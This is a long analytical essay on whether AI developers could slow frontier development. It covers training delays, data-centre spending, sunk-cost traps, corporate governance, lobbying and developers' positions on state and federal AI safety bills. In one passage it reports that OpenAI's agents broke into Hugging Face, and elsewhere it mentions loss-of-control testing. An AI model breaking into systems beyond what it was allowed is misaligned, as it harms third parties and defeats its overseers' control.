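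Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh, but they ended the day of the announcement up 15.9%, at $106.45. The rise is not good evidence that shareholders like delays. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims overblown, but investors who believed them had a strong reason to buy that was unrelated to pacing.

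*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. That response was friendly but required little of OpenAI. A waiting period of its own would matter more, because Amodei's strategy depends on competitors copying what Anthropic does.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doesn't accept Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record of sacrifices validates its strategy. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. This seems fair, since the June withdrawal would look like restraint to anyone who saw only that two models were no longer available. Some other delays that appear voluntary may have similar causes.

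Mowshowitz also objects to the strategy itself, because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate. In his view, getting competitors to match those standards does not make up for also pulling them towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If he is right, losing first place would reduce Anthropic's influence but not eliminate it, so the safety argument for never falling behind is weaker than it sounds.

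### Delays that companies can afford

Companies chose all but one of these delays, and they hold back more readily when it costs them less. In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety staff ask for ten delays, which would cost $1 billion, $2 billion and so on up to $10 billion. If the managers agree only when the cost is $3 billion or less, outsiders see three delays with an average cost of $2 billion, while the average for all ten is $5.5 billion. An estimate based only on the delays that took place would therefore be well under half the true average.

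Anthropic's November announcement looks like a case of this. It came three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2 and 11 days after the company's stock market debut, when Anthropic had a new product to sell and plenty of cash. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with an argument that points the same way. If AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and only 60% with someone else there, he says, then stopping alone is a bad bet, and the ideal speed is no slower than everyone else's. A company that reasons like this will hold back only as far as it can without losing its place.

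OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain away. The company didn't choose when its model would fail the tests, and October was a bad time to have nothing new because sales were flat and Anthropic was about to launch. Together with the June order, the decision is the best evidence that a leading developer can lose several weeks of sales from a frontier model and keep its position.

No company has tried a long slowdown in training, and one can't estimate the harm to the company by multiplying the harm from a short one. Suppose the leader is 13 weeks ahead and each postponement sets it back the full six weeks. It would still be one week ahead after two postponements, but five weeks behind after three. Its customers might hardly notice the first two delays and start leaving after the third. If Lifland is right that postponing a pretraining run sets a company back by days, not weeks,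 the leader could do it many more times, but it would also have to stop much more than pretraining to slow AI appreciably.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international deal. He still wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to testing this plan.

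Anthropic may soon face a somewhat harder test than the first six weeks. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone training again if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. By then its rivals will have had another six weeks to catch up, and Fable 5.2 will no longer be new.

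## What investment decisions show

A developer can postpone a training run for six weeks while signing 30-year leases on data centres. The leases are better evidence of how fast it expects to develop AI, because it will owe the rent even if it later decides to slow down. Four American companies build most of the data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft. The table shows how their planned capital expenditure for 2026 (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) changed during the year. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after it has paid for those assets.

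| Company | 2026 plan in January | In July | In October | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn | +$18.6bn |

In October, the four companies' spending plans reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes an S&P Global analyst who puts spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025 and expects $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70% over the past twelve months, to about $62 billion, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AI is not the only cause,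 since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the last quarter.

These plans cover a single year. The four companies and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion of future spending by the end of October, $1.3 trillion of it on leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count relayed by the Chinese site IT Home. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, because Meta's total includes consumer gadgets and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists a further $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

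### Customers or stronger models

A company that stopped developing stronger models might still need more chips every month to run its existing ones. So it matters how much of the spending serves customers and how much trains new models, but the companies' accounts don't separate the two. Alphabet reports that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, but it can use most of what it bought for either purpose. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that a "significant portion" of its computing power would go towards training models, growing the core business and delivering new products, but he didn't say how much would go to each.

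Amazon's spending on servers for its cloud customers may also support AI development. Its cloud business, AWS, which rents computing power to other companies, accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter. AI developers are among the cloud companies' biggest customers, and they may use the servers they rent to train their next models. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, OpenAI and Anthropic make up about half of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have yet to fill.

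Ordinary demand is growing fast too. Third-quarter revenue rose by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, so much of the construction would probably make sense even if nobody were racing to build stronger models. The companies don't publish enough for outsiders to work out how much. This overlap also lets cloud companies say they are only meeting customers' orders, while their largest AI customers say competition requires them to place those orders.

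### The fear of underinvesting

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting (Axios, *Tech's AI message to Wall Street*, 2024). Zuckerberg made a similar case to analysts in October 2025, saying, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting" (Bloomberg, *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors*, 2025). Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, expressed the same idea at a conference in October 2026: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026).

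On the 2026 earnings calls, executives talked more about opportunity. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was investing aggressively "because the potential is huge". In October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "demand that exceeds supply" persisted. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google.

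None of this requires a rival. Suppose that a unit of computing capacity loses $10 if nobody uses it, and that a company without it misses $30 of profit if customers turn up. If *p* is the probability that they do, building is worthwhile when

30*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

or whenever *p* is above 25%. Even a monopolist should then build capacity that will probably stand idle. Now add a competitor who keeps any customer it wins, so that missing the sale costs $90 in the long run. The threshold falls to 10%. In this example the fear of a rival explains only the units with between a 10% and a 25% chance of finding a customer, and ordinary demand explains the rest.

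Jassy's and Hood's remarks fit expected demand better than fear of rivals, while Porat's and Zuckerberg's worry about being late fits both explanations. However, executives have a reason to emphasize demand to shareholders, who would take "our rivals leave us no choice" as a warning about returns. But even if fear of a rival explains much of the spending, these executives fear losing business, which is different from the fear in the July petition and gives the public much less reason to accept extra danger.

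### Whether plans follow rivals

If rivals force a company to spend, its plans should change when theirs do. Between January and October, Amazon raised its spending plan by 10%, Alphabet by 11% and Meta by 12%, using the midpoint of each range. The similar increases could reflect matching, but they could also reflect the customers, suppliers and reporting calendar that the companies share. Meta raised its range in April on the same day that Alphabet reported (Fortune, 2026), so neither could have been responding to the other's announcement that day. Higher memory chip prices would also raise every company's budget at once without adding capacity.

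A better study would compare how companies revised their spending plans after a rival surprised the market, for example with an unexpected model release or a sudden jump in spending, with how they revised them in ordinary quarters. It would also have to control for chip prices. Nobody seems to have published such a study. An analyst who follows the big companies closely told Fortune in February that they were "in a game of leapfrog now," but that is an informed impression rather than a measured result.

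Meta has no large cloud business to fill its data centres, yet its capital expenditure in the third quarter equalled 54% of its revenue. That might reflect compulsion or a founder's conviction. Apple, by contrast, "has effectively sat out the AI race", according to TweakTown. Its experience shows that a rich technology company can decline to enter, but not what happens to one that enters and then slows down. Apple has suffered anyway, because other companies' data-centre building has pushed up the price of its components.

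Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Azure's growth still sped up, from 43% to 48%, and Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after the results. The shortfall was only about a tenth, for one quarter, and investors expected Microsoft to make it up, but it should still have hurt a company with no room to slow down.

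There is also no sign that anyone built less because of the September endorsements of pacing. Hassabis, who supported Amodei's essay, works for Alphabet, one of the four big spenders, but doesn't set its budget. In October Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan and still expected spending to "increase significantly in 2027". Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Meta raised the bottom of its spending range. Musk's car company, Tesla, cut its 2026 plan from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, but Semafor had reported after earlier results that Tesla was already behind on spending.

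Six weeks was hardly long enough for a change in investment to appear, since companies order chips and buildings many months ahead. Amodei's proposed limits also apply much more to how developers use new models than to how many data centres anyone may build. The detailed 2027 budgets, which the companies will publish early that year, will be a fairer test. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars unless AI development slows considerably.

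### How a company builds its own trap

Big technology companies have signed long contracts for memory, computing and buildings. For that reason, Advisor Perspectives (2026) in July called it "wishful thinking" to assume, as investors once did, that the companies could stop spending if demand for AI disappointed. Suppliers borrow against those contracts, as Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains, so a slowdown would also hurt lenders and builders.

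An example with invented figures shows how a contract changes the cost of slowing down even when the competition stays the same. Suppose a developer will earn $60 billion next year at full speed and $50 billion if it slows. It needs $40 billion of computing power at full speed and $30 billion at the slower pace. If it rents by the month, it has $20 billion left either way, so slowing down costs it nothing. If it has already signed for the full $40 billion, slowing down halves what is left, to $10 billion. If it has signed for $55 billion because it expects to grow, slowing down turns a $5 billion surplus into a $5 billion loss.

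High valuations create similar pressure. When investors pay for years of rapid growth, a delay can lower the share price, which also reduces the pay of employees who hold shares. The pressure is greatest just before a company sells stock. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November. If news of a slowdown had lowered the offer price by 5%, the company would have raised about $4 billion less. After the sale, a company can more easily afford a delay.

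In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a game that shows how people bid themselves into such a position. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose A has bid 90 cents and B has bid 80, and they take turns raising their own bids by 20 cents.

| Who decides | Result of stopping | Result of raising, if the other then stops |
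|---|---|---|
| B, who has bid $0.80 | loses $0.80 | bids $1.00 and breaks even |
| A, who has bid $0.90 | loses $0.90 | bids $1.10 and loses $0.10 |
| B, who has bid $1.00 | loses $1.00 | bids $1.20 and loses $0.20 |
| A, who has bid $1.10 | loses $1.10 | bids $1.30 and loses $0.30 |

If A stops at the last line, the two have paid $2.30 for one dollar. Yet no single raise was obviously foolish. With each raise, a bidder risked another 20 cents for a chance to be 80 cents better off, which is a good bet if the other side is more than 20% likely to give up. That calculation is the same at every line, however much the bidders have already spent. They can avoid the trap before the bidding starts, or get out of it by agreeing to stop together.

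Unlike the auction, AI can have more than one winner, as the growth of all three cloud businesses suggests, and a company that loses keeps its data centres. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was getting many offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". If that is right, Meta could stop training frontier models and rent out the machines at a profit. This would be harder if many developers slowed at once, because they are the ones who would otherwise rent the machines. So data centres may be less of an obstacle to slowing down when a company does it alone than when all developers do it together. One would expect the opposite if competition compelled developers to keep up.

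### Whether a self-made constraint excuses

Courts have long dealt with people who plead a constraint they helped to create. In a 1935 Privy Council case, a Canadian company had chartered a fishing trawler that needed a government licence. It applied for licences for five boats, received three, and gave them to other boats. It then argued that it couldn't use the chartered trawler and so need not pay for it. The court made it pay because, although the shortage of licences was real, the company had chosen which boat would go without.

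AI developers are often in a similar position. Competition limits what they can afford, but they choose how much to borrow and sign for, and so decide whether they will have to give up caution to meet those commitments. A developer might answer that rivals would have taken the chips if it had waited, so competition forced it to sign the contract too. That answer is fair for capacity it needed to stay in business, but much weaker for capacity that makes sense only if the company grows at full speed for ten years.

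What the company knew when it signed also matters. In 2022 few managers could have expected to want a slowdown within four years. A company that signs a 20-year lease after asking governments for the tools to pace AI can't claim it didn't foresee that it might want one. It could instead pay for the right to postpone delivery during a safety pause. If a landlord would accept a 2% surcharge, that right would cost $2 billion on a $100 billion contract. Buying it would be good evidence that the developer wants to be able to stop.

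A developer may be unable to afford a slowdown, even if that is a bad excuse for not slowing down. If slowing down would now bankrupt it, governments have to deal with that, whoever is to blame. For instance, they might let the developer postpone its payments without accepting that its past choices justify any further risk.

### What investors can compel

Shareholders in the biggest companies have lately pushed more against spending than for it. An investment manager told Fortune in July that investors once welcomed higher capital expenditure, but that "now it is the less the better". In October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, the worst in its history, after it reported record spending and disappointing search revenue. Tesla is an exception, since Semafor found its investors worried that it was spending too little on AI. Shareholders also have limited power over Meta, where Zuckerberg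 controls most of the votes, and Alphabet, where Google's founders do. It is hard to argue that investors are forcing managers to spend when many investors are selling shares because of the spending.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. It protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. It would very probably protect a board that delayed a model for months because it feared a disaster.

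The law would also protect a board that refused to delay, because it permits restraint but requires little of it. Only shareholders, and not members of the public whom an AI system might harm, can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price on the day Anthropic announced its training delay, $2 million bought fewer than 19,000 shares, so investors could easily start a lawsuit, though they would struggle to win it.

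The two companies' governance arrangements further limit investors' control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI's directors therefore can't cite a duty to shareholders as a reason to release a model they think is unsafe, though it is less clear whether the speed of research counts as a question of safety. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.

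Investors can always stop providing money, whatever a company's charter says. This matters most to a developer that spends more than it earns and has large bills coming. After its share sale, Anthropic is much better able to disappoint its investors than it was a year ago.

### What goes to safety

A developer that wants to slow down but can't should be keen to spend on safety work that doesn't slow it down, since competition doesn't prevent that. Outsiders can barely check whether developers do this, because the large ones don't regularly publish what share of their money or computing power goes to safety, and the line between safety and product work is unclear. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same work as either.

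The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The pledge covered a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2% of the total. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had repeatedly asked for computing power and never received anything close to the promised 20%.

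If Anthropic's 533 first-day signatories were 9.8% of its staff, as the estimate based on LinkedIn suggests, it employed about 5,400 people in July. The 100 or more it is now moving to safety and security would then be about 2% of the company. The total share is higher because other employees already do such work. This count also doesn't include how much computing power they will have, which may matter more than their number. Anthropic and OpenAI could each publish the share of their computing power that goes to safety and security every quarter and let their embedded evaluators check it, with almost no harm to their competitive position.

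## What lobbying records show

If a developer says it can't slow down unless its rivals do, legislators can pass a rule that binds them all. Lobbying is therefore the strongest available test of whether a company means what it says about slowing down, since it may have to obey any rule it helps to pass. The test has a large gap, because the main bills so far require safety plans, incident reports and audits but don't limit how fast a company may train its models, so a developer could support all of them and still prefer to race.

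### What the filings contain

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying every quarter. A filing lists the amount spent, the subjects, often the bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress and agencies that lobbyists contacted. It usually omits the company's position on a bill. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026, and the company listed export controls and AI safety standards among its subjects. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cloud computing and privacy, but these lists don't show which company wanted stricter rules.

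| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m | $6.0m | $13.1m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1m | $5.3m | $9.4m |
| Microsoft | $2.6m | $3.0m | $5.6m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $2.0m | $3.5m |
| Nvidia | $1.3m | $1.25m | $2.5m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | $2.2m |

The first-quarter figures are in Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, and the second-quarter figures are in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites a lower Financial Times figure for Google, about $6.5 million for the half-year. The difference is probably because Issue One includes more of Alphabet's filings.

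*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) again ranks Meta first in lobbying spending for the third quarter, with $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies in that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO must have counted something that Issue One left out, perhaps the fees of outside lobbying firms, so the 23% growth is easier to trust than the $7.5 million total.

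These are small sums for such companies. All six together spent about $36 million in half a year, which Meta now spends on data centres and equipment in under three hours. A company could easily afford to lobby for a rule it hoped would fail, so the size of its lobbying budget is poor evidence of sincerity. It is also poor evidence of whether the company is lobbying for or against restrictions. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the quarter when the government took its two newest models off the market, and it probably spent some of that money trying to get them back.

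Lobbying through trade associations reveals even less about a company's position, because an association represents many members at once and can fight a bill that a company would rather not oppose under its own name. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against New York's RAISE Act. The bill covered companies such as OpenAI and Meta, but the associations' lobbying doesn't show which companies wanted the bill opposed. Federal filings also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed most of the AI safety laws.

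### Election money

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but dark money groups don't have to, so a donor can stay hidden by giving to a dark money group that then gives to the super PAC.

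| Network | Main known funders | Money reported | Spent on candidates by 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter regulation) | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | $125m by February | $36.0m, through Think Big and American Mission |
| Public First Action (stronger regulation) | Anthropic | $40m from Anthropic by September | $26.8m, through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC |
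| Meta's committees | Meta | $65m planned in February | – |

Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) gives the February figures, and Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) gives Anthropic's $40 million. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* totals the spending from federal filings. The money passes through committees whose names don't mention AI, so a voter who sees an advertisement from American Mission or Defending Our Values is unlikely to guess who paid for it.

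Unlike lobbying filings, election filings show whom a committee supports or attacks. The committees that favor lighter regulation spent $8.2 million against candidates, nearly all of it against Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act. Groups that want stronger rules spent $15.0 million supporting Bores, but he lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI safety law would hurt their careers. The committees for stronger regulation spent about three-quarters as much on candidates as those against it, although the head of a nonprofit told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

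Brockman is one of the most powerful people at OpenAI, but his donations are evidence about him and only indirectly about the company. OpenAI's statements on particular bills are better evidence of its position.

### Where companies stood on the main bills

| Measure | Public positions | Changes sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024): safety plans, audits and liability | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic eventually said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Anthropic wanted to limit penalties before any harm had occurred; OpenAI preferred federal rules | The governor vetoed it |
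| California SB 53 (2025): published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI opposed it | OpenAI wanted voluntary codes and federal agreements to count as compliance | Became law, without the audits in earlier drafts |
| New York RAISE Act (2025): safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic supported it; trade associations opposed it | The associations asked the governor to reject it | Became law |
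| Ten-year bar on state AI laws (2025) | Large technology companies backed it; Anthropic opposed it | Anthropic wanted a federal transparency standard | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026): yearly outside audits | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it | OpenAI wants other states to copy it | Became law |
| Massachusetts evaluation rule (2026) | Anthropic supports it; OpenAI and Google object | OpenAI wants yearly audits, as in Illinois | The Senate passed it; talks with the House continue |
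| Federal audits and testing (2026) | OpenAI backs a bill that requires audits; Anthropic proposes testing and a power to block models | Anthropic opposes a broad bar on state laws | Not enacted |

Anthropic has mostly supported binding rules and has asked for tougher ones as its models have improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company earlier preferred transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have missed them. This is a reasonable explanation of why Anthropic wanted a weaker SB 1047, though a company that simply disliked the bill could have given it too.

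OpenAI's position has changed more. In an August 2025 letter, it asked California to "harmonize" its rules with others by treating developers as compliant with state law if they had signed a voluntary international code or a federal testing agreement. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, calls this an attempt to water down an already light law. Around the same time, a legislative committee removed SB 53's audit requirement, which would not have applied until 2030, but there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

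A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the same law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The break-in can't fully explain this change. OpenAI had already endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits by mid-July, a week before it disclosed the break-in, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Because Congress is deadlocked, OpenAI tries to set national policy by campaigning state by state, a strategy its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism." OpenAI may support audits because it has come to see the danger as greater, or because it expects audits anyway and wants other states to copy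 the mildest version.

### Bores's charge

Massachusetts helps to distinguish between these motives because its Senate went further than Illinois. The Senate's provision would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let independent evaluators assess, every 120 days, whether their models could cause a catastrophe, such as one that killed or injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The results would be public. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) summarises these terms and adds that the state could not stop AI development because of a bad result. The House's version has no such provision. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) explains that the bill will die unless the two chambers agree by 5 January.

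In September Bores accused technology companies of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" and trade associations "to do the very opposite". Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

OpenAI tried to weaken the Massachusetts provision. Its policy executives wrote to legislators objecting to the text and suggesting yearly audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. An evaluator in Massachusetts would examine the danger itself, while an auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety rules. A company with lax rules could therefore pass the Illinois audit. Leading companies also release new models about every four months, so they might replace two models between yearly audits.

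But OpenAI took much the same position in its letters as in public, and asking for weaker audits is not "the very opposite" of supporting them. Bores's charge fits the trade associations better. In July, CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, commented on an earlier Massachusetts text that required only a yearly audit of compliance. They said they supported "thoughtful and workable approaches" to AI governance, but that the audits raised "significant practical and implementation concerns" which legislators should address before going further. So they resisted roughly the rule that OpenAI says it prefers. Any member that supports yearly audits could show this by publicly disagreeing with its association.

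Legislators also had a compromise before them in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, an amendment combining a yearly compliance audit with a public risk report that developers would have to update at least every 180 days. A company that objected only to the frequency of outside evaluations could have backed a similar measure.

The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* lists Google among the companies at odds with Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill. A few weeks later Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, said he supported Amodei's call to slow down. Hassabis doesn't run Google's lobbying, and one can want a slower pace without wanting three evaluations a year. Still, a legislator who heard from both Hassabis and Google's lobbyists would have had trouble working out what Google wanted.

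Bores is not a neutral source, because he just lost an election in which a committee funded by OpenAI's president attacked him and groups on Anthropic's side supported him. But his bias doesn't change what OpenAI's letters contain.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied in Axios that AI companies should have formal rules for telling the public about serious incidents, and acknowledged that OpenAI and other companies still lacked them. His reply didn't address the charge about audits. OpenAI gave a better answer in Massachusetts, where it argued that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result" and that very frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help people defend themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also endorsed a federal bill in September.

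The concern about delay has some merit because defenders need good models quickly. But the state couldn't use a bad review to hold a model back, so any delay would come mainly from preparing for evaluators. The maximum fine is $3 million, which OpenAI takes in about every half hour, so the publication of an embarrassing result would hurt a company more.

Anthropic and Google would face the same reviews, so OpenAI would not fall behind them by complying and can't easily blame them for its objection. The objection is therefore some evidence against the view that competition alone prevents OpenAI from being more careful. It is weak evidence about a slowdown, because the provision wouldn't require one. Anthropic's support is weak evidence too, because the company already published risk reports and had less to change.

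### China as an argument against rules

AI companies, as well as politicians, have used the threat of China to argue against regulation. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for looser copyright restrictions, huge investments in infrastructure and protection from hundreds of state laws. The Verge Today reports that OpenAI cited the threat of China throughout these requests, and gives SB 1047, which California's governor had already vetoed, as an example of the kind of law OpenAI had in mind.

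Supporters of the 2025 bar on state AI laws used the same argument. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said the country was in a race with China and that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the bar used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Minkin reports in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that the large technology companies backed the bar heavily while spending record sums on lobbying.

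An objection to state audits based on competition with China applies equally to federal audits, because neither would bind a company in China. OpenAI now supports federal audits, so either it has changed its mind about China or its main objection was always to having many different rules. The objection to different rules is legitimate, since two states can require different tests of the same model and a company then pays for both. But companies that mention China make this complaint about paperwork sound like a matter of national survival.

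### Would Anthropic's rules protect Anthropic?

Anthropic's proposals go well beyond the state laws. In June, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that this was far more than Washington was seriously considering and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

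In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and wants people to be able to sue AI companies for harm caused by carelessness even if the companies obeyed the law. Mowshowitz quotes the passage on lawsuits with approval.

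Carney (2026) makes a different criticism in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, calling the companies' role "regulatory robbery" rather than capture and arguing that big business has no need to capture regulations it created. But a company can write a rule that hurts itself, so it is necessary to look at the rules' terms.

| Proposal | Who is exempt | Who bears most of the cost | Would it slow Anthropic? |
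|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and audits | Developers of models below the threshold | Large developers that do little testing now | Slightly, since it already does much of this |
| Power to block a model | The same | Whoever builds the most dangerous model, often the leader | Yes, if one of its models failed |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the law | Companies without them | Hardly, since it has them already |
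| 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build others | Developers of less capable models | The leader | Yes |
| States free to go further, lawsuits still possible | Nobody in particular | The companies with the most customers | Perhaps |

The speed limit is the hardest to explain as a moat, because it would restrict the leader first. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for this kind of research, so the law would add 46 to 76 days. If new models come out about every four months, the company couldn't use its best model for this research for half to three-quarters of the time. The refusal to limit lawsuits also counts against the moat theory, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales has a lot to lose in court.

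A testing requirement is more open to suspicion because it weighs more heavily on smaller developers. Suppose testing costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion, and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. An exemption protects start-ups, but a developer just above the threshold still pays a far larger share of its revenue than Anthropic does. A threshold based on computing power can also come to cover smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $200 million today will cost $50 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Legislators could avoid most of this by raising the threshold regularly and subsidising tests for medium-sized developers. Anthropic's reaction to such changes would be some evidence of its motives.

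Amodei says Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. His claim is therefore right about frontier companies and start-ups, but doubtful for medium-sized rivals. Sacks replied in August that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than America on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, though these hardly affect the pace of frontier research.

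Long queues would be a good reason to oppose a badly staffed agency. But they would hurt the companies that release the most advanced models, including Anthropic, so this objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants regulation to eliminate its competitors. Both could hold only if Anthropic could withstand the wait much better than its rivals could, which is plausible when the rival is small but not when it is Google.

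The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the company still wanted mandatory testing in November. That is better evidence than a proposal from a company that had never had a model blocked. Some of Anthropic's other requests would place little burden on it, however. It also wants Congress to pass three bills tightening chip export controls, which would mainly restrict Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them.

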